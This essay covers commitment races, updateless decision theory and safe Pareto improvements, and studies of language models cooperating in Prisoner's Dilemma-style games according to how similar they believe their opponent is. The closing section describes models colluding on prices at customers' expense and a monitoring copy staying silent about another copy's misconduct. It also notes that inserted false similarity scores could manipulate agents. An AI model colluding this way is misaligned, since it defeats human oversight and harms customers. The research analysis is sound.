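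Better foresight can make the race to commit worse, because committing helps a driver only if the other driver foresees it. If the other foresees the commitment half the time and otherwise goes straight, the expected payoff of committing is −4.5, compared with 0.45 if the other foresees it 95% of the time. Thinking for longer is also risky, because an agent may discover that the other has already committed, and its best response is then to swerve. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit now and think later. As a group, the agents would do better to learn about each other first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

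Kokotajlo's main example involves two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies. The first counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of its best possible payoff. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. The disagreement behind such a war could be small. Suppose they are dividing some fuel, and the first system values its share in proportion to the amount, while the second values its share in proportion to the square root of the amount. The Nash solution gives the first system 66.7% of the fuel, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If each system insists on the solution that favours it, their claims add up to 104.9% of the fuel.

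One objection is that capable agents would see this coming and make more sensible commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. Others object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system might do it by altering its code and might also care less about its reputation. These replies show only that a race could happen, and Kokotajlo was unsure how serious the problem would prove to be.

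### Which information to use

Martín Soto's essay on updatelessness traces these races to a trade-off that applies to every piece of information. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can respond well to that fact, but others may exploit the dependence. Ignoring the fact preserves the agent's strategic advantage but risks a foolish action. In Chicken, the relevant fact is what the other driver will do.

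| The other driver | Result of committing to go straight | Result of looking first |
|---|---|---|
| works out one's policy and responds | 1 | −1 |
| always goes straight | −10 | −1 |
| always swerves | 1 | 1 |
| goes straight against anyone who committed, and otherwise swerves | −10 | 1 |

Neither policy is better against all four, so the agent has to rely on a prior over opponents. A prior that works well in one population will work badly in another.

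The trade-off remains even when an agent does not know the other's actual move, because the agent can also learn by thinking. By working through some elementary game theory, it may learn what the other is likely to do, just as Drescher's agent learns a forecast by running a weak predictor. The agent cannot avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it does not, the agent is relying on its prior again.

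Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an agent doesn't need to fear information if it reacts as its past self would have wanted. But the past self must still decide which facts its later actions will depend on, and two agents with different priors may make incompatible choices. Demski describes a meeting between two such agents as a race to make the least informed decision.

Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race, arguing that an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do, so neither agent really decides first. Soto answered that the agents don't know their own outputs while they are still thinking. If one of them believes that going straight makes the other more likely to swerve, it has a reason to stop thinking and go straight, but not if it thinks the other's act is independent of its own.

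Wei Dai no longer presents UDT as a solution to these problems. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists seven puzzles that it raises or leaves open:

1. People care about themselves in particular, but someone about to be copied would want both copies to do well, and each copy may later care only about itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no such self-centred values.
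2. Commitment races extend to the order in which agents think, and the obvious way of ignoring mathematical facts does not clearly work.
3. UDT treats disputes about how to reason from one's own existence as differences in preference. It is unclear whether that is right, or where those preferences would come from.
4. A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
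6. UDT assumes that an agent knows its own source code, which people do not.
7. Nobody has settled how to define what would follow if a computation had a different output.

The fourth puzzle is easy to check in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT, 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. The UDT agents cooperate, because they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. As far as Dai knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven puzzles.

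### Whether capable agents would coordinate easily

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to find a way around such races because they would gain so much from it. Soto thinks this overlooks what happens when both sides become more capable. Beating a human at Go is a fixed task that a good enough player will manage, but beating a copy of oneself does not get easier as one improves. More capable bargainers can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share. Soto considers it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily from the outset.

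Competition might eliminate reckless agents. An agent that commits in 20 games, each with a 5% risk of a crash, has a 64% chance of crashing at least once. One crash could be enough to ruin it, even if committing gives good results on average. But an agent that always gives way may gradually lose everything to those that don't. Soto leaves open which effect would be stronger. Much would depend on how many agents of each kind there were at the start.

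*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist another agent's influence simply by not simulating that agent until after committing. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the narrower claim that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, a suitable rule could stop the overlap from escalating into disaster. Such a rule would help in the fuel example, where the claims exceed the supply by about 5%, but it would help less in Chicken, where a driver can only swerve or go straight.

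Soto agrees that practical fixes may make the problem small for agents that actually exist, even if nothing removes it for every possible prior. This seems the right way to judge the remedies, since each may help without working against every opponent.

### Conditional commitments

A driver could commit to swerve if the other driver has made the same commitment, and to go straight otherwise. Two drivers who do this get 0 each, and neither can gain by switching to an unconditional commitment. But if one of them meets a driver who always goes straight, they crash. The commitment could be changed to swerve for such drivers, but then a driver who always goes straight would get 1 against it, so drivers would again have a reason to go straight unconditionally.

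A compromise is to go straight against a committed driver with some probability s, just high enough to deter commitment. The committed driver then averages 1 − 11s, which is below the 0 from mutual swerving once s exceeds 1/11. At s = 10%, the committed driver averages −0.1, and the driver who carries out the threat averages −1.9, compared with −1 for always swerving. The threat is worth making if others take it into account before they commit. Otherwise it lowers the threatening driver's average by 0.9 without deterring anyone.

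Two players in Chicken can still crash when they act through programs that can read each other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows this problem with two assistants that are scheduling a meeting and want different times. In a Chicken version of the example, each player suspects that the other will submit the program "swerve if my opponent's program is 'always go straight', and otherwise go straight". The best reply to that program is "always go straight". If both players are confident enough in this guess, both submit "always go straight" and crash.

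Delays in checking cause a similar failure. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. A waiting period might prevent this. Each agent would announce a commitment and later confirm or withdraw it, depending on what the others had announced. But this works only if agents cannot bind themselves outside the procedure, and they might race to decide what they will confirm.

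### Revising the prior

An updateless agent may commit before it has thought of some important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that an agent that later thinks of such a possibility should ask what prior it ought to have started with, then follow the policy that looks best by that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent does not condition on what it has seen. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski last edited in 2026, describes the aim as combining the advantages of updating and not updating.

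In one version of Chicken, Alice faces a perfect predictor who moves first. She assumes that the predictor will respond to her policy, so she commits to going straight and expects it to swerve. She sees it go straight, and only then realizes that some predictors might be "crazy" and go straight whatever her policy is. Let c be the prior probability of meeting a crazy predictor that, on reflection, she should have assigned. With the payoffs used here, going straight whatever she sees has an expected payoff of 1 − 11c, and swerving when the predictor goes straight has a payoff of −1. She should therefore swerve if c is above 2/11, or about 18%. If she settles on c = 1/2, going straight has an expected payoff of −4.5, so she swerves and loses 1. A closed-minded agent would have kept to its original plan and lost 10.

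If Alice settles on a c of only 10%, she goes straight and crashes. Having seen the predictor go straight, she can be sure it is crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. But her policy depends on her revised prior, not on this evidence. Open-mindedness therefore prevents the crash only if she comes to think that crazy predictors were fairly likely from the start.

A normal predictor can also exploit Alice. It foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight and gets 1. Macé and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which an agent revises its policy only if doing so would not let others exploit it in this way. Under this rule, Alice keeps going straight, and she crashes if the predictor is crazy. They show that no rule can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by the revised prior,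 and they prefer the exploitable version. This is sensible where a crash is ten times as bad as giving way, but it rewards opponents who can make an agent think of a possibility that leads it to swerve.

### Replacing the crash

If drivers can't agree on who should win, agreeing to make crashes less harmful can leave them both worse off. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −C, then in the mixed equilibrium each goes straight with probability 1/C and gets an average payoff of −1/C. Reducing C from 10 to 5 raises each driver's probability of going straight from 10% to 20% and lowers their average payoff from −0.1 to −0.2.

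A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves everybody at least as well off, no matter how they would have played without it. For example, two sides heading for war over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

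*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) finds such changes without predicting who would win. It assumes that players ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. Under these assumptions, both players should prefer a new game if every outcome is better for both of them than the matching outcome of the old game, even if each expects to win.

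*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) builds such games out of symbolic moves. Each driver writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have already committed to what they will do on the road for each pair of words. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose one driver can also concede, which gives the other driver 3 and the conceder −2 whatever the other does. Nobody would choose this, because swerving never gives less than −1. But conceding gives the two drivers a total of 1, which they can share through payments so that every payoff x becomes 0.5x + 0.5. If both write "straight", they crash with probability 45% and otherwise both swerve, which averages −4.5 each.

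Without the extra option, no such agreement exists in this game, even with payments. The drivers' payoffs add up to 0 in every outcome except the crash, so improving any of these outcomes for one driver would make it worse for the other. The payoffs 1, 0 and −1 must therefore stay the same. If shifting and rescaling the payoffs keeps two of these numbers the same, it also keeps −10 the same.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this with an outside bettor. The drivers promise that if both write "straight", they will both swerve on the road and pay the bettor 10 each. They sell the bettor this promise beforehand and split the price. A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium thinks there is a 1% chance of receiving 20, so the promise is worth 0.2, and each driver gains 0.1 whatever happens.

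| What the drivers write | Ordinary Chicken | With the option to concede | With an outside bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| both "swerve" | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0.1 each |
| one "straight", one "swerve" | 1 and −1 | 1 and 0 | 1.1 and −0.9 |
| both "straight" | −10 each | −4.5 each | −9.9 each |
| Average in the mixed equilibrium | −0.1 each | 0.45 each | 0 each |

In all three games, each driver writes "straight" 10% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so neither agreement makes the drivers more aggressive. With the bettor, nobody crashes, but the drivers still pay heavily if both write "straight".

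The bettor's scheme works only if the drivers have made no earlier commitments. Otherwise they could raise the price by first binding themselves to behaviour that makes a payout more likely. They must also not learn the price before they play, since a high price would suggest that the other driver is likely to write "straight". The scheme therefore helps only agents who have not yet started racing to commit first and who can both make binding agreements and payments.

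DiGiovanni and colleagues' approach doesn't need a bettor. Their programs first work out what would happen by default, then try to renegotiate if the result is wasteful. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept in place of a crash. One driver's list might contain every outcome that leaves the other driver with −1 and itself with anything from −1 to 1. If the other driver's list is the same with the roles reversed, the only outcome on both lists is −1 each, which they can produce by crashing 10% of the time and otherwise both swerving. Both would do better if they always swerved, and they will if both lists include that outcome. But even without it, the lists limit each driver's loss to 1, which is what a driver would lose by giving way.

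The guarantee assumes that neither side expects the other to punish a willingness to renegotiate. The safety net may also change how the drivers play. If both know that a crash will turn into −1 each, going straight is never worse than swerving and is better when the other swerves. Both may then always go straight and get −1, which is worse than their average of −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. The method therefore protects against disaster, but it may leave drivers who would seldom have crashed worse off.

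Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that payments made these improvements much more common, but also tended to make choosing between them harder, because players could then argue over how to divide the gains. DiGiovanni (2026) warns that people or AI systems could lock in commitments that rule out safe improvements.

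### Binding oneself to a contract not yet computed

In Chicken, the contract that Nesov would have agents accept in advance could again be a hash of their source codes, used here to decide who goes straight. Before they compute the hash, each agent expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, which is better than the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium. Afterwards, the agent that must swerve gets −1, but it would get −10 if it went straight too.

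The contract must also specify how to treat agents that do not follow it. If a follower obeys the hash against a driver who always goes straight, it averages −5.5. If the contract requires followers to swerve for such drivers, ignoring the contract earns 1 and following it earns 0. The contract could include the threat to go straight against them 10% of the time, which would make ignoring it unprofitable. But if two agents follow different contracts, each may treat the other as an outsider and carry out the threat.

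Waiting to compute the hash also leaves open which contract to use. A hash that favours one agent 60% of the time gives that agent an average payoff of 0.2 and the other −0.2, and once both have accepted the contract, neither gains by disobeying it. An agent can work out these averages without computing the hash, so it can still try to commit first to the contract that favours it.

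## Language models playing against similar models

Companies run many copies of the same language model at once, so two AI agents that interact may use the same model to make their decisions. Researchers can therefore test some of these ideas by telling a model how similar the other player is and having it play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

When they are not told that the other player resembles them, recent models consistently defect in games played only once, whether or not they reason at length first. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this using CoopEval, a test suite they built to compare ways of getting models to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues, who proposed similarity equilibrium, then used the suite to see what changes when a model learns that the other player resembles it.

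Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and instructed each to maximize its own points. They told the model that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was similar to the model's own by a given percentage, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They defined similarity as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. The model then stated a probability for each action. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level.

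Six models always defected when the stated similarity was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. All six reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero above that. The oldest model, GPT-4o, randomized at every level and cooperated only slightly more as the stated similarity rose.

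Ten answers give only a rough estimate. A model that cooperates a quarter of the time would still defect in all ten answers about 6% of the time, so the exact shape of Haiku's curve is uncertain. But chance cannot explain why six models went from always defecting to always cooperating.

### How the models use the number

Kundu and colleagues also read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Models that cooperated had often calculated an expected payoff, but they made different assumptions about what the other agent would do if it did not follow their choice. Most often, they assumed it would defect, as standard game theory recommends, which gives the same 50% threshold as similarity equilibrium. In a few answers, the model assumed the other agent would do the opposite of whatever it did. If s is the stated similarity, the expected payoff is then 2s for cooperating and 3 − 2s for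 defecting, so cooperating is better only when s is above 75%. Haiku made this second calculation in one answer at 80% similarity, got 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated.

These are the thresholds for two different quantities, the chance that the other player follows a switch and the chance that the two choices match. The prompt does not make clear which one the percentage measures. Between 50% and 75%, the two readings lead to opposite choices, which may be why some models switched gradually. At exactly 50%, Kimi cooperated in one answer because the two options had equal value and mutual cooperation was possible. In another, it defected because defection was safer if the number was slightly wrong.

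Even at 100% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini and Haiku sometimes reasoned that defection is better whatever the other player does, that an identical reasoner would notice this too, and that both would therefore defect. They accepted that the choices would match but never considered what would happen if both cooperated. If Haiku relied on this argument more as the similarity approached 100%, that would explain why its cooperation collapsed there.

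To examine the reasoning on a larger scale, Kundu and colleagues had another model check the answers for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for a player's own payoff was important at every level of similarity, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. This suggests that the models cooperated because they expected to gain from it, although their written reasoning may not show what produced their choices.

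The models' response to different payoffs is stronger evidence. Kundu and colleagues also made cooperation more valuable, which lowers the threshold to 20% in one game and 10% in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached nearly full cooperation much earlier in these games, at between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 should leave the threshold at 50%, and it did not qualitatively change the models' behavior. We would not expect this difference between the two kinds of payoff change if the models simply became friendlier on reading the word "similar".

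Gemini also followed the calculation more closely when it reasoned more. On its highest reasoning setting, it always defected below 50% and always cooperated above it. When Kundu and colleagues replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the four outcomes, models usually assumed the standard numbers and calculated as before.

### Three players, Chicken and a change of wording

The models did much worse in the public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at 60% similarity. DeepSeek never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity, and Haiku stopped contributing altogether.

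The threshold is 50% similarity here too, but at 60% similarity a player gains only 0.1 on average by contributing, compared with 0.2 by cooperating in the two-player game. The calculation may have been harder for the models, or the smaller gain may have had less effect on their choices.

In Chicken, most models started close to the mixed equilibrium and swerved 90% of the time. Almost any similarity score made them swerve more often, and usually they swerved every time. This is slightly too often under similarity equilibrium, where only exact copies should always swerve. If the other driver would follow a change of strategy with probability b, each driver should go straight with probability (1 − b) / (10 × (1 + b)), which is about 3% when b is one half. A driver gains a little by going straight very occasionally, because both drivers will seldom do so at once.

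Gemma did the reverse at 0% similarity and always went straight. Its stated reason was that a completely different driver would not make the same choice, so going straight was safe. This treats 0% as a guarantee of opposite choices, but in similarity equilibrium it means only that the other driver's choice is independent. Two drivers who both interpret 0% as Gemma did can therefore crash.

Rewording the same information also changed some models' behaviour. Kundu and colleagues told models that the other agent was, for example, "30% different" instead of "70% similar". Gemini hardly changed, DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Haiku always defected. Kundu and colleagues had dropped an earlier prompt that said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", because models interpreted "similar" in incompatible ways, including as a resemblance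 in values or style. The main results therefore come from a prompt that told the models to think about shared reasoning.

### Scores that measure nothing

A similarity score gives a player reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will decide. To test whether models' choices depend on this, Kundu and colleagues told the models which test the score supposedly came from. The ten possibilities included moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire and a survey of interests with items such as driving a bus. Two of the ten were pure noise. In one, an outside process tossed a coin 100 times for each agent, ignored anything the agent wrote, and compared the two sequences.

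The choice of test made surprisingly little difference. Gemini and Haiku cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma identified coin tosses and die rolls as irrelevant, but at a score of 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Haiku's curve also changed shape when the prompt named any test, with cooperation rising steadily with the score and generally high from 60% upwards.

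| Model | Two-player dilemma | Three-player game | "Different" instead of "similar" | Score from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | rises to full cooperation | high rates from 60% | almost unchanged | cooperates at high scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | rises to full cooperation | 42% at most | slightly less cooperation | defects, except sometimes at 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | rises to full cooperation | only at 100% similarity | only at 0% difference | defects, except sometimes at 100% |
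| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70%, then falls to zero | none | none | cooperates at high scores |

The coin-toss result looks like superstition, but people can behave similarly. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. The prompt also partly caused the result, because after describing the coin tosses it stated that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 90% similar to the model's own. The prompt told the model to think hard about how important the test was, so a careful reading should have revealed the conflict, but the model might have accepted the statement about decision-making and ignored its source.

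Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that somebody had computed a similarity score but it was unavailable. Together with the results for different payoffs, this suggests that several models calculate sensibly with a similarity score but do little to check whether they should use it. Anyone who can insert a false score into an agent's instructions could exploit this.

### Measured similarity and actual play

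Kundu and colleagues then replaced the invented scores with measured ones. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests: moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire, Newcomb-like problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. One kind of score was how often two models gave the same answer. For the other kind, a model read another model's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and judged how similar the two models were.

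Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models gave very different answers but still judged themselves highly similar. They judged themselves less similar when they saw only the other model's answers, so they may have been recognizing a familiar style of explanation more than a shared way of reaching conclusions.

The models then played the standard Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, knowing only the score. In this game, the average payoff is 1 plus the proportion of decisions that are cooperative, so the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues report imply these rates of cooperation:

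| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questionnaire | 71% | 63% |
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

The highest cooperation rate, 80%, came from letting models judge each other's explanations on the personality questionnaire without the answers. The rate would also be 80% if GPT 5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated. In that case, if each model also played a copy of itself, GPT 5.4 mini would average 2.6 and the others 1.6. The cooperators would be relying on a similarity to GPT 5.4 mini that held on the questionnaire but not in the game, where it would defect whatever they concluded.

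A better test would compare how two models respond to the game itself. Kundu and colleagues designed one that compares the strategies two models choose at each level of stated similarity. However, they used it only as a label for invented scores and did not measure how similar the models that played each other were. The test would probably have shown that GPT 5.4 mini was an unreliable partner for the others.

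Other arrangements give agents stronger reasons to cooperate. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports CoopEval results on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means full cooperation. Six models averaged 0.07 without any of these arrangements and 0.59 when they played repeatedly. A mediator that could act for them raised the average to 0.70, and contracts with payments that depended on their actions raised it to 0.80. Showing a player's past behaviour to new partners raised it to only 0.32, and a version that showed more information reached only 0.23.

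Similarity scores produced results between 0.40 and 0.80 when the models judged each other, and up to 0.73 when the scores came from matching answers. These results look competitive with those for mediators and contracts, but the comparison favors similarity because its figures come only from the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, while Tewolde's averages cover four dilemmas. When Tewolde simulated populations in which more successful models became more common, mediators and contracts brought cooperation to almost 1. In such populations, a similarity score that failed to expose a defector like GPT 5.4 mini would help it spread.

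### Copies, strangers and inferred similarity

Kundu and colleagues described similarity with a number. Za and colleagues looked at whether it matters that the other player is a copy of the same model. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the models cooperated as much with correlated strangers as with correlated copies.

This is good evidence against one simple explanation, that models favour their own kind. It may also help explain why models in earlier experiments changed their contributions to a shared pool when told that the other player was the same model, identified by name. The name may have suggested that the other player would reason as they did. Telling models to be "rational", however, had opposite effects in different model families, perhaps because the word can suggest either the dominance argument for defection or the argument from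 shared reasoning.

In their 2026 work on foundation models, Meulemans and colleagues gave agents no similarity score. The agents had to infer similarity from either the full history of their play against each other or a history of how each had played against the same third parties, and they settled into stable cooperation. The third-party history is more informative about the mechanism because it mainly reveals how the other agent decides, while a history of direct play also gives agents ordinary reasons to reward cooperation and punish defection.

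Such records are also harder to misread than a percentage, because an agent that has seen another defect in similar circumstances does not need to guess what "80% similar" means. But the agent may use the record not only to judge similarity but also to forecast in detail what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues withheld such records during play so that agents had only the percentage to rely on. The two designs complement each other, though only the one that shows records resembles how agents would usually meet.

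Models may also cooperate more with similar models when nobody mentions the similarity. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, studied 276 pairs of models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, though they also produced less novel and creative work. The link remained after controlling for differences in performance. This result shows that similarity can help models work together, but not that either model reasoned about the similarity.

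### Answers to Newcomb-like questions

In a separate line of research, researchers question models about decision theory directly. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. Epoch AI describes 537 questions, of which 407 test understanding and have correct answers, while the other 130 ask which choice the model favours. One question describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies, in which one copy chooses first and the other cannot see that choice.

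*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions about understanding correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. The best models evidently know what each decision theory recommends, so a model that defects against its copy may be doing so deliberately rather than by mistake.

In the first tests with these questions, models that understood decision theory better were more likely to favour EDT's answers over CDT's. Anthropic found the same link when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. In the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an essay on that model's system card, Emery Cooper, one of the makers of DTBench, counted 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper thought FDT gave the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT could not explain most of the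 disagreement.

Cooper left out another 16 questions that don't clearly measure a preference. In one of these, an assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant is obliged to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily give the same answer. Including such questions makes a model look less favourable to EDT than it is.

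Anthropic repeated the evaluation in June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) reports the same link between understanding and agreement with EDT. Understanding and agreement also rose when the models spent more computation on each question. The *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 do not list a decision-theory evaluation in their contents.

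The models may be moving towards FDT rather than EDT; the two theories agree on most of these questions. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. This is suggestive, but there were only 12 such cases, and no expert checked whether Mythos 5 was right about what FDT recommends.

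One of the 12 cases was the problem about a scandal and a perfect predictor who demands $100 million. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT recommends. But it recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and referred to "the expected answer". Its choice may therefore reflect what it had read, or what it thought the examiner wanted, more than how it would treat a real blackmailer.

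### Why abler models favour one-boxing

Later DTBench results showed that the link is strongest among Anthropic's models, for which the correlation between rejection of CDT's answers and understanding was 0.97. It was 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all models together. A model's general ability still predicted its preference in a scenario after controlling for how well it understood that scenario. This is evidence against the explanation that all models share a leaning and more capable models merely express it more accurately.

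Nobody knows why models favour one-boxing. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test in which every major model took one box, lists as a possible explanation that models learn from internet discussions of decision theory, which often favour one-boxing. Some models may have learned the preference from the output of others, and training in which several agents work together might also encourage it. But Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning should push models towards CDT, because many of its methods reward actions for the results they cause.

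A model's stated preference can also change with the wording of the prompt. In another informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked normally and one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think for itself. So a model's agreement with EDT on a questionnaire is only weak evidence that it will cooperate with a copy of itself when its instructions reward defection.

### From small models to current ones

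Kundu and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive models, usually with little reasoning. Developers have since released considerably stronger models. The basic result seems likely to carry over to them, because Gemini followed the expected-payoff calculation more exactly when it reasoned for longer, and more capable models tend to reject CDT's answers more often. Stronger models might therefore cooperate more reliably with partners they believe to be similar.

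Stronger models might also be harder to mislead. A model that can explain what each decision theory recommends should be able to notice that coin tosses are not evidence about the other player. Kundu and colleagues expect that future models may examine similarity scores more critically, but nobody has tested whether the strongest models do. Stronger models are probably more likely to keep using similarity in their calculations than to keep believing any score they are given.

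Differences between developers make any forecast uncertain. One study compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games and more than 800,000 decisions. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The researchers could not infer these tendencies from capability tests.

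Those figures are consistent with the finding that recent models defect in a single dilemma, because the comparison included repeated games and games in which cooperation is easier. But they show that a result for one model may not hold for its successor. GPT 5.4 mini did not cooperate at 100% similarity, which could be a lasting feature of OpenAI's models, a weakness of small models or a result of one round of training.

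### Cooperation at other people's expense

Kundu and colleagues also tested models on their pricing game, in which the two sellers do best if both charge the highest price. Gemini behaved much as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation between the sellers in this game is collusion against their customers. If the sellers reach the high price by reasoning about their similarity, there is no agreement or exchange of messages for anyone to discover.

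The same problem arises when a company uses one copy of a model to check the work of another. Suppose both would gain if neither reported the other's misconduct. A copy that treats its own silence as evidence of the other's silence may choose to stay silent, even if the two never communicate. Anthropic gives this as a reason why models inclined towards EDT might be harder to use to monitor copies of themselves. Using a monitor from another developer would weaken the link between the two models' choices, but perhaps not by much, since models from different companies judged one another to be highly similar.
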